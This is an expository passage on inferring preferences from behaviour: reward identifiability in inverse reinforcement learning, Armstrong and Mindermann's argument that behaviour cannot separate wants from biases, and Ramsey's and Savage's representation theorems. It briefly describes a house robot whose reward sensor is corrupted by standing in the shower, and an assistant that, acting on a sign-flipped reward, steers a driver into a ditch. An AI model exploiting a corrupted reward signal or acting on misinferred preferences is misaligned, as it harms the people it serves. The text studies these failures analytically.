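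$$V(s) = -\ln P(\text{anchor} \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \text{anchor})\,V(s')$$

The only unknown is *V*, and the equation has a single solution. Once the observer has *V*, he can calculate every other reward. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the model specifies.

Kang calls the anchor a mere normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The driver example shows that both are right. Suppose the observer knows that going round has a reward of −2, but has to assume a reward for being in the ditch. Whatever he assumes, he can fit her behaviour on the icy road by setting the crossing reward to −2.7 − 0.09 × (ditch reward). But his assumption changes what he predicts she will do once the council grits the road. He predicts that she will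 cross 85% of the time if he assumes −30, 53% if he assumes −10, and 33% if he assumes 0.

Some predictions are correct even if the anchor is wrong. If we know how much a toll matters to the driver, adding it changes the crossing reward by the same amount under each assumption and leaves the transition probabilities alone, so all three versions predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues and van der Laan and colleagues, who found classes of predictions with this property. Rolland and colleagues proved a similar result for rewards inferred from several environments. If the transition matrices are linearly independent, predictions can hold in a new environment even when the reward isn't fully identifiable.

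An anchor is most convincing when it comes from the situation being studied. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of readers who pay for serialised fiction by the episode. Readers can stop at any time, and it is reasonable to assume that those who do get nothing more from the story, good or bad. By setting the value of leaving at zero, the researchers could separate the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones. There is no equally natural anchor for a driver in a ditch.

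### How much data it takes

All these results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Recent work studies how quickly he can approach the answer with a limited number of observations.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights are identifiable. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sequences of expert behaviour, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many sequences. When each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate, and the squared error grows in proportion to the number of features. Their measure of error counts mistakes less in weights that have little effect on behaviour, so those weights may still be badly wrong.

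If the reward isn't identifiable, an estimate can converge quickly on the wrong one. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) study a single environment with continuous states and make no assumption about features. The squared error of their estimate falls more slowly as the state gets more complicated. With states described by four numbers and values that vary fairly smoothly, it falls roughly as 1/√*N* for *N* observed steps. But the estimate converges on a reward they select by convention, the one with the smallest average square among all those that fit. For the driver who fears the ditch, that reward makes a morning in the ditch only 0.45 worse than going round, when the true gap is 28. Watching her on the same road for longer would only bring the estimate closer to 0.45.

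More environments would help, but demonstrations take effort to collect, so the choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method for choosing them. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still uncertain about.

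After the warm-up, the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, and adding redundant environments doesn't slow it down. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations there are, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. The proofs assume known features, a known level of noise and an expert who follows the choice rule. Another version allows for imperfect experts and adds an error proportional to how far they fall short.

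In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from sets of ten randomly generated environments, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. In some sets, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree. Other sets mixed near-duplicates with outliers. The figures are the worst loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

| How the method learned | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
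|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from having several environments, and choosing among them cleverly added little. Choosing cleverly added much more when the set was uneven. The bottom two rows show that a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new ones than a plain copy of the expert's policy. The usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better than copied behaviour, but here that was true only when the demonstrations came from varied environments.

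A second experiment used 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up, a variant the proofs don't cover, needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

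### What the observer must already know

These results depend on the choice rule. An error in β does little harm if it is the same factor everywhere, because it rescales all the rewards and leaves the predicted choices in new environments unchanged. But if the driver chooses more carefully on ice than on a clear road, the observer will attribute some of that care to her preferences. And if he doesn't know what kind of planner she is, he can't justify even the first step, inferring differences in value from log-odds.

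The reward function must also stay the same across environments. If part of the driver's loss comes when she slides, rather than the next morning in the ditch, then the average immediate reward for crossing rises when the council grits the road. An observer who assumes this reward is fixed will mistake two different reward functions for one.

The most demanding assumption is rational expectations. Suppose the driver who fears the ditch hasn't heard about the grit. She still thinks her chance of crashing is one in ten, so she keeps crossing 36% of the time. The observer, who assumes she knows the new odds, combines her behaviour on the two roads and finds exactly one reward function that fits, up to a constant. It gives the ditch a reward of about −1.5, implying that she is indifferent between a morning there and a morning on the road.

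With more actions or more environments, there may be no reward that fits all the data, and he would then at least know that one of his assumptions is false. Here he could vary the true risk as often as he liked and never find that out. A driver who is indifferent to the ditch crosses at the same rate whatever the risk, and so does a driver who is terrified of it but never learns that the risk has changed.

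## The case that behaviour cannot separate preference from bias

When the observer compared icy and gritted roads, he already knew the rule that turned the driver's values into choices. Usually he would have to infer that rule from the same behaviour, and people's mistakes are often systematic. On the pessimistic view, he cannot learn both what the driver wants and how well she pursues it, however much of her behaviour he observes.

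The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an informal case for this view in 2015. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thought it was still wide open.

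The lookup table would be enough to imitate the driver, but to help her drive better, the observer has to know which of her actions are mistakes. He can't learn this from predictive accuracy, because a model that treats a crossing as a mistake and one that treats it as a preference can both predict it. Christiano thought that simple models of error, such as random noise, were good enough for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

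### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into mathematics. They describe a person by a planner *p* and a reward function *R*, and write the resulting policy as *p*(*R*). The planner covers everything that comes between wanting and acting, so false beliefs and inattention belong to it as much as errors of reasoning do. If π is the person's actual policy, the pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with it when

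$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy π perfectly and knows how the environment works, so watching the person for longer would teach him nothing more. He can only choose among the compatible pairs. The policy picks a single action in each situation, which keeps the notation simple, but a situation can include the whole history so far and whatever makes the driver cross on some mornings and not on others.

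Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses an *indifferent planner*, which ignores the reward function and always returns π. With this planner, the driver would cross the ice on the same mornings whether she wanted to avoid the ditch, wanted to end up in it or cared only about the colour of the road signs. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function is still possible.

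Observing behaviour in a second environment often removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, which remains even when the observer knows the planner, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between preference and bias. If the observer grits the road and the driver starts to cross more often, he can add the new behaviour to the indifferent planner's list of what she does, and every reward function still fits.

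Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The result can also be stated in terms of probability. To work out how likely the driver's policy would be if she had a particular reward function, the observer has to average over the planners she might have. He first has to decide how probable each planner is, and he can't determine that from her behaviour.

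Inattention alone can produce the same result. Suppose that only one option occurs to the driver each morning, sometimes crossing and sometimes the side road. Her reasoning is faultless, because she always takes the best option she considers. But with only one option in mind, she would take it whatever she wanted, so every reward function fits her behaviour. The study of insurance deductibles avoided this problem only by assuming that households considered some minimum number of options, an assumption their choices could not have confirmed.

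### The cost of not knowing

Suppose an assistant takes over the driving for a driver whose reward function could be anything. Its *regret* is how much less reward it earns for her than the best possible driving would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, however the assistant drives, its regret could be at least half the largest possible regret.

This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. Without information about how the sensor fails, the robot can't rule out that the shower really is good and that the readings it gets for baking cakes are the faulty ones.

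The proof pairs each reward function *R* with its mirror image, 1 − *R*. Suppose the assistant drives for 100 mornings, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and that under *R* the best possible driving would earn a total of 90 and the worst would earn 10. Each morning's two rewards add up to 1, so driving that earns 80 under *R* earns 20 under the mirror image. The worst driving under *R* is the best under the mirror image, where it also earns 90.

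| Total earned under *R* | Regret under *R* | Total earned under the mirror image | Regret under the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The two regrets always add up to 80, so one of them must be at least 40. If *R* is the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst driving, 80 is the largest possible regret, and 40 is half of it. The driver's behaviour is compatible with both *R* and its mirror image, so it doesn't help the assistant choose between them.

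This is a bound on the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think *R* is a thousand times as probable as its mirror image could drive to suit *R* and expect to lose very little. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising because it allows every conceivable kind of corruption, and Armstrong and Mindermann say much the same about allowing every conceivable planner. Inferring preferences therefore depends on finding good reasons to favour some planners over others.

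### Simple explanations with the wrong reward

Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that an observer can't rule out the indifferent planner, which seems contrived, by preferring simple explanations. Scientists use that preference to choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of data points, so an observer might expect it to work for planners too.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of it. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The policy therefore costs hardly more than the simplest compatible pair. From the policy, a few more instructions build three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

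| Planner | Reward function | The driver this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and drives as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
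| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

As an invented example, suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits. If running its planner on its reward function adds 50 bits, and turning the result into one of the degenerate pairs adds another 50, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. In an ordinary programming language, the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if constructions like these never add more than *c* bits, and prove that in such a language all three degenerate pairs come within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair.

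A separate construction works on any pair, including the one that correctly describes the driver. Define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that does with a reward function what *p* would do with its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If the driver wants to avoid the ditch and does so imperfectly, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to end up in the ditch and is consistently bad at getting there. The second description is only two minus signs longer than the first, one on her preferences and one on how she acts on them. An assistant that acted on the second description would steer her into the ditch whenever it could.

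Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time doesn't count against the indifferent planner, which takes about as long as the policy itself. It does count against the greedy pair if the planner has to run the whole policy once for each action it compares. But that pair can be almost as quick if the planner may read the program that computes the reward, detect that it contains the policy, and run the policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an observer could use the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half.

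### Whether the true explanation is more complex

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, but not that the right pair, the one that matches our judgements about what the driver wants and where she goes wrong, is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with mostly qualitative arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of the right pair, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

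One argument is that the right pair has to contain more detail than a degenerate pair. In *anchoring*, for example, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. One well-known experiment used the last digits of each person's social security number. The right pair would need to specify how large the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most prone to it. A degenerate pair contains none of this, because the indifferent and greedy planners never fall short of the maximum reward, and the anti-greedy planner falls short by the same amount at every step.

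They also argue that the right pair depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the right pair does depend on the judge, a description of the driver's biases also contains information about the culture and history of the person who wrote it, and the driver's policy doesn't contain that information. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that infers preferences from behaviour.

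The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that these comparisons are the wrong ones. The correct pair may be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce the driver's policy. If she acts as she does because she pursues certain wants in a certain flawed way, the shortest program for her behaviour might consist of exactly those wants and flaws. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then have to contain that program too, plus a little extra.

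Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because similar reasoning would imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and there are degenerate ways to do that as well. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws a list of everything that ever happens, or the initial conditions could be the list and the laws do nothing.

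Armstrong replies that the right pair determines both the policy and how far the driver falls short in every situation, so it must take more information to describe than the policy alone. Kokotajlo answers that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already computes it from the driver's wants and flaws, describing the shortfalls as well takes no extra information. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but points out that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases.

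Kokotajlo seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists. Whether he is right about people is partly an empirical question, which depends on whether the most compact description of a human brain has separate parts corresponding to wanting and pursuing. Christiano's picture of human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction gives some reason to doubt that it does.

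The sign flip is harder to answer. We could describe the ditch as a reward of −30 and have the driver look for the highest number, or describe it as +30 and have her look for the lowest. Any difference in length between the two programs is too small to matter. Kokotajlo responds that every theory has a twin like this, including theories in physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that such twins do no harm in physics, because a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions about everything. But an assistant that has to act on the driver's preferences must choose between *R* and −*R*, because they would lead it to take opposite roads.

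This also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the single symbol "0" could stand for the right pair, and every other pair could take millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. A language with a rich built-in vocabulary for human motives might well make the right pair short. Armstrong thinks the task feels easy to us because the division into wants and mistakes is simple given a human understanding of other minds. But whoever chose such a language would be supplying the answer to the question about planners rather than learning it from the driver's behaviour.

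### One planner for many tasks

An observer who watches the driver cook, shop and play cards as well as drive might assume that she plans the same way in every task, which would prevent him from inventing a new planner for each one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider a version of this assumption in which a person uses the same fairly simple planning algorithm in sufficiently similar environments. They note that even this is a strong assumption, because people often have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

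Assuming that a person plans the same way in every task rules out some of the odd planners, but not an anti-rational one. Someone who maximises her reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises the opposite reward in every task, so a single anti-rational planner fits all her behaviour. To learn a planner from data, Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Watching many people instead of one doesn't remove the difficulty, because even if they all share a planner, reversing both the planner and all their rewards predicts the same behaviour.

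### Evidence from inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking at how someone reaches a decision seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and judges from his confident betting that he has the tens. Armstrong writes in *Poker example* that her call constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences but neither separately.

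Suppose we could read the program that Alice runs. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call if that chance is below one half. Both programs make the same decision here, but the first looks like a program for winning money and the second like a program for losing it.

That reading relies on knowing that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and neurons aren't labelled. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggests that brain scans could supply some of the labels, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. The theorem wouldn't cover this evidence, because it concerns only what people do. But someone still has to decide which brain processes count as preferences.

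An earlier post of his, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, shows how much that decision can matter. It describes an agent so simple that we know its entire algorithm. The agent presses one button over and over until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider uses the switch again and it returns to the first. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch works like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome social duty. Or the switch may change which button the agent enjoys pressing. All three interpretations fit the algorithm equally well.

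One can reasonably object that such an agent, like a retractable pen, has no preferences. Armstrong answers that much human behaviour resembles the agent's, because it is swayed by influences that we can't confidently class as relevant or irrelevant to our values. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, he treats preferences as something we attribute to an agent. This is similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we explain behaviour by treating an agent as if it had beliefs and desires.

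### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. We would soon find out what Alice wanted by watching how she responded to Bob's flirting, or what she did after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He says we succeed because we already assume a great deal about how people who want love or money behave. An agent could want love and yet act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, but we wouldn't recognise her as human.

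Armstrong and Mindermann call what we add a *normative assumption*. It favours one planner–reward pair over another when both produce the same policy, so no observation of behaviour could establish it. In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong concludes that if nothing in the world could show the assumption to be true or false, it is part of the definition of a person's reward function rather than a method for discovering it. We can then ask only whether the definition suits our considered judgement.

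His own proposal is to assume that people's regret is a guide to what they want. He imagines a man who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. For simplicity, the planner is either fully rational or fully anti-rational. Without further assumptions, the man might prefer either gift, since he may simply like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that his regret is accurate, he prefers the sword.

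Even then he might be anti-rational. He could want the sword, want to lie about it, and lie so badly that he tells the truth. Armstrong then lets the man do something to improve his chance of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and is glad afterwards to have it, he is probably rational. An anti-rational man could still do both, but he would need a more complicated planner that fails differently when he acts than when he speaks. After several variations on the experiment, a preference for simple explanations starts to be useful again.

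For the driver, the assumption would settle the sign of the reward. If she climbs out of the ditch and says that she should have gone round, she dislikes the ditch. But people don't always mean it when they express regret, so the observer needs to know when to believe her. If the conditions for believing her become complicated enough, he again has to separate preferences from noise with nothing to guide him. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, but this requires assuming that their answers are accurate.

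A second post in the series uses anchoring to show how much of our idea of bias consists of judgements about what ought to matter. Suppose buyers offer more after hearing a high number than after a low one. Nearly everyone calls that a bias. Suppose instead that they offer more after the seller compliments them than after he insults them, as Armstrong expects they would. That seems less clearly a mistake. If the exchange is also broadcast to the public, he regards paying less to someone who has insulted you as perfectly rational. The change in price could be identical in all three cases. We judge them differently because we think insults and reputation, unlike random numbers, are relevant to what a person wants.

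Armstrong hopes that a machine could learn these shared assumptions from people and then apply them to anyone. A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the methods people use to infer preferences are as unidentifiable as the preferences. Armstrong agreed that extracting those methods would be no easier, but he didn't think it was impossible.

A simpler assumption may be enough for an observer. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want, for example, excludes the sign flip. More recent work looks for assumptions that are weaker than the Boltzmann rule but still strong enough to support inference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still learning and may choose badly at first. In one version, they assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall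 from the best fixed way of behaving shrinks towards zero over time. In another, they assume that her choices gradually approach the Boltzmann rule. They prove that some methods of inferring her reward have guarantees under these assumptions, and that in other cases no method can have any.

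## The case that choices among bets fix both beliefs and values

Assuming that people do better than chance rules out the sign flip, but not much else. Decision theorists usually assume far more. They assume that a person always chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value to her of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. They also let the observer choose which options to offer. The driver on the icy road has only two options, and an observer who could offer her any bet, on any event and with any prize, would learn far more from her choices. Several theorems give conditions under which he would learn both her beliefs and her values.

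### Ramsey's method

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first such method in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He got around the trade-off between belief and value by starting with an event for which an observer could find the bettor's belief without knowing any of her values.

The event has to be one she doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called *ethically neutral*. For most people, a coin landing heads is such an event. The observer offers the driver a choice between two bets. The first gives her a clear run over the ice if the coin lands heads and puts her in the ditch if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first bet. If she is indifferent between the bets, but not between a clear run and the ditch, she must believe in heads to degree one half.

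The observer can then use the coin to build a scale for her values. He can call the ditch 0 and a clear run 100, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. An outcome she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the two is worth 50, and one she likes exactly as much as a toss between that outcome and a clear run is worth 75. He can place other outcomes as precisely as he likes by repeatedly halving the gaps.

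Finally, he uses the scale to measure her other beliefs. Crossing the ice is itself a bet, which pays a clear run if she gets across safely and the ditch if she doesn't. Suppose she likes it exactly as much as a certain detour worth 90. Then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{u(\text{detour}) - u(\text{ditch})}{u(\text{clear run}) - u(\text{ditch})} = \frac{90 - 0}{100 - 0} = 0.9$$

She puts her chance of ending up in the ditch at one in ten. The observer has separated her belief from her dislike of the ditch, which would not have been possible from her crossing rate alone.

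The coin has to be neutral because, if she cared how it landed, her indifference between the two bets could reflect both belief and value. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a theorem that doesn't require this neutrality.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known result of this kind in 1954. He described a decision in terms of *states*, the ways the world might be, and *consequences*, what might happen to the chooser. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state.

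Savage began with beliefs rather than values. If the driver would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she presumably thinks rain more likely. One of his conditions requires her to give the same answer whatever the prize. Another requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers it in any particular state that matters to her choices. If her preferences among all acts meet these and a few other conditions, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and one utility function *u* apart from its zero and unit, such that she prefers act *f* to act *g* whenever

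$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

(Savage needs infinitely many states, so in his version the sum is an integral.)

The theorem assumes a particular planner, so it can't rule out the sign flip. It also requires an enormous amount of data, because the driver must have preferences among all possible acts, which are assignments of consequences to states. Three consequences and only ten states already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acts. Nobody could offer her many of these, such as the act that puts her in the ditch if she gets across safely and gives her a clear run if she crashes, so the data that would suffice include choices no observer could see.

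### When the worth of a prize depends on the state

Even all of those preferences do not fix both beliefs and values. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and a pound is worth 1 to her whether or not it rains. Jane thinks the chance is only 0.25, but money matters more to her when it rains, perhaps because she then needs a taxi. A pound is worth 2 to her on a rainy day and 2/3 on a dry day.

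| Bet | Expected utility for Ruth | Expected utility for Jane |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| £12 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.75 × 8 = 6 |
| £4 in any weather | 4 | 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2.67 = 4 |

Ruth and Jane rank every possible bet alike, because Jane's probability for rain is half of Ruth's and her rainy-day utilities are double, while her probability for dry weather is one and a half times Ruth's and her dry-day utilities are two thirds as large. More generally, we can multiply each state's probability by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one, without changing how bets are ranked. Someone who put the chance of rain at one in a thousand could also bet exactly as Ruth does, if money mattered enough to her in the rain. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*,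 concludes that we can safely infer from such preferences only that someone who cares what she wins in some event gives that event a probability above zero.

This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem. If utility is the same in every state, only one probability function fits the preferences, but we can't tell from the preferences that utility is the same in every state.

In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated the difficulty with bets in two currencies. In a version with simpler numbers, a pound will be worth either two dollars or one dollar tomorrow, and a woman is indifferent between winning £1 if the rate is two dollars and winning £1 if it is one. If we assume that pounds are worth the same to her in both states, she thinks the states equally likely. If we assume instead that dollars are worth the same to her in both,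 she must think the two-dollar rate half as likely as the other, with a probability of one third. Both assumptions satisfy Savage's conditions and fit her bets equally well.

The economist Robert Aumann had raised the problem in a letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli considers several ways the husband might react to her death, and imagines that the husband is a surgeon whose opinion she wants before she decides whether to have the operation.

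Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. Savage's method would infer that he puts her chance of survival at two in three. If money would mean nothing to him without her, the method would infer that he is certain she will live. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's conditions in both cases, so the observer can't tell from them that the inference is wrong, and his wife may consent to the operation because of an opinion he doesn't hold.

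Some reactions do break the conditions. The husband thinks his wife has an even chance of dying. If her death would make him more cautious, so that the value of money to him would then grow only with its square root, his choice of bet can depend on the size of the prize. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a one in ten chance and can occur only if she lives than on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. An observer could tell from this reversal that the conditions had failed, but not what the husband believed.

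Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the consequences, because the husband is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money. Redescribing the consequences removes the violations but introduces acts that make no sense, such as one that guarantees "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in the states where it fails. Baccelli also objects that redescription rules out every case of state-dependent utility by stipulation, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health.

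### What extra data would help

An observer who only wants to predict bets needs just the product of a state's probability and the utility of a prize in that state. If he needs to separate the two, watching how people's bets change through ordinary learning won't help. Suppose both women know that a certain type of cloud is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. When they see one, Ruth's belief in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and Jane's from 0.25 to 0.5, but they still rank every bet the same way.

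The economist Jacques Drèze proposed using choices by people who can affect the events they bet on. Such people's bets are usually hard to interpret. An archer who stands to win $100 if he misses may miss on purpose, so the bets he accepts don't reliably show how accurate he thinks he is. But what people do to influence the outcome is also evidence about their values. If the driver takes care on the ice even when a bet would leave her just as rich in the ditch as out of it, then staying out must be worth more to her. Drèze's method doesn't help with the husband, because he can't affect how the operation turns out.

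Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead use preferences among hypothetical lotteries that specify the chance of each state as well as the prize. An observer might ask Jane to imagine that the chance of rain is 50%. She would then be indifferent between an extra £10 if it rains and £30 if it stays dry, so money is worth three times as much to her in the rain. In her real bets, she is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. She must therefore think rain is a third as likely as dry weather, giving it a probability of 0.25. Ruth would be indifferent between equal sums in rain and dry weather in both the hypothetical and the real bets, so her belief is 0.5.

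This method can recover the belief of the husband who would enjoy money half as much. It can also distinguish a man who is sure his wife will live from one who wouldn't care about money if she died, although it can't find the second man's probability. But Baccelli points out that these preferences aren't choices. Jane has to say what she would choose if she held a belief she doesn't hold. The full theorem also requires her to compare a lottery in which rain has a 30% chance with one in which it has an 80% chance, and nobody gets to choose between beliefs about the weather. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. An observer who trusts such answers might as well ask Jane how likely she thinks rain is.

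A real forecast could replace the imagined one. If a trusted forecaster announced a 50% chance of rain, Ruth would still prefer £12 if it stays dry to £10 if it rains, while Jane would switch to the bet on rain. But this works only if both women believe the forecaster's figure, and the observer has to assume that they do.

### Preferences among propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by having people rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I cross the ice". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory, but it doesn't determine probabilities uniquely. Set the value of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero. If a probability *P* and a value *v* fit someone's preferences, so do

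$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,v(X)\bigr), \qquad v'(X) = \frac{v(X)}{1 + c\,v(X)}$$

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cv*(*X*) positive for every proposition. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and values them at −1 and 1. With *c* = 0.5, her probability of rain becomes 0.25 and its value −2, while dry weather gets a probability of 0.75 and a value of two thirds. Her preferences therefore don't even show whether she thinks rain less likely than dry weather.

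This allows less freedom than Savage's framework with state-dependent utilities, because a single number *c* governs every change. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her, only *c* = 0 would keep all the probabilities positive, so the probabilities would be unique. But the absence of any such limit is a strong assumption about anyone's values.

### Whether the numbers describe a mind

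Researchers also disagree about what a successful representation would show. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, distinguishes *constructivists* from *realists*. Constructivists take preferences as fundamental and use probabilities to represent patterns in them. Realists think probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause preferences. A strict constructivist can say there is no further fact about whether Ruth and Jane differ. That is hard to accept in the surgeon's case, because his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances, not to hear a summary of his bets.

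Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against using representation theorems to infer a person's beliefs and values. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

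To rule out such a mind, one could claim that beliefs and desires are whatever produces preferences in the right way. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this extra claim needs its own support. If it is a claim about actual people, the evidence is against it. People drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments have repeatedly found violations of the conditions the theorems need. If it is a definition, evidence can't refute it, but it may not be about beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, and most people won't have beliefs or desires as it defines them.

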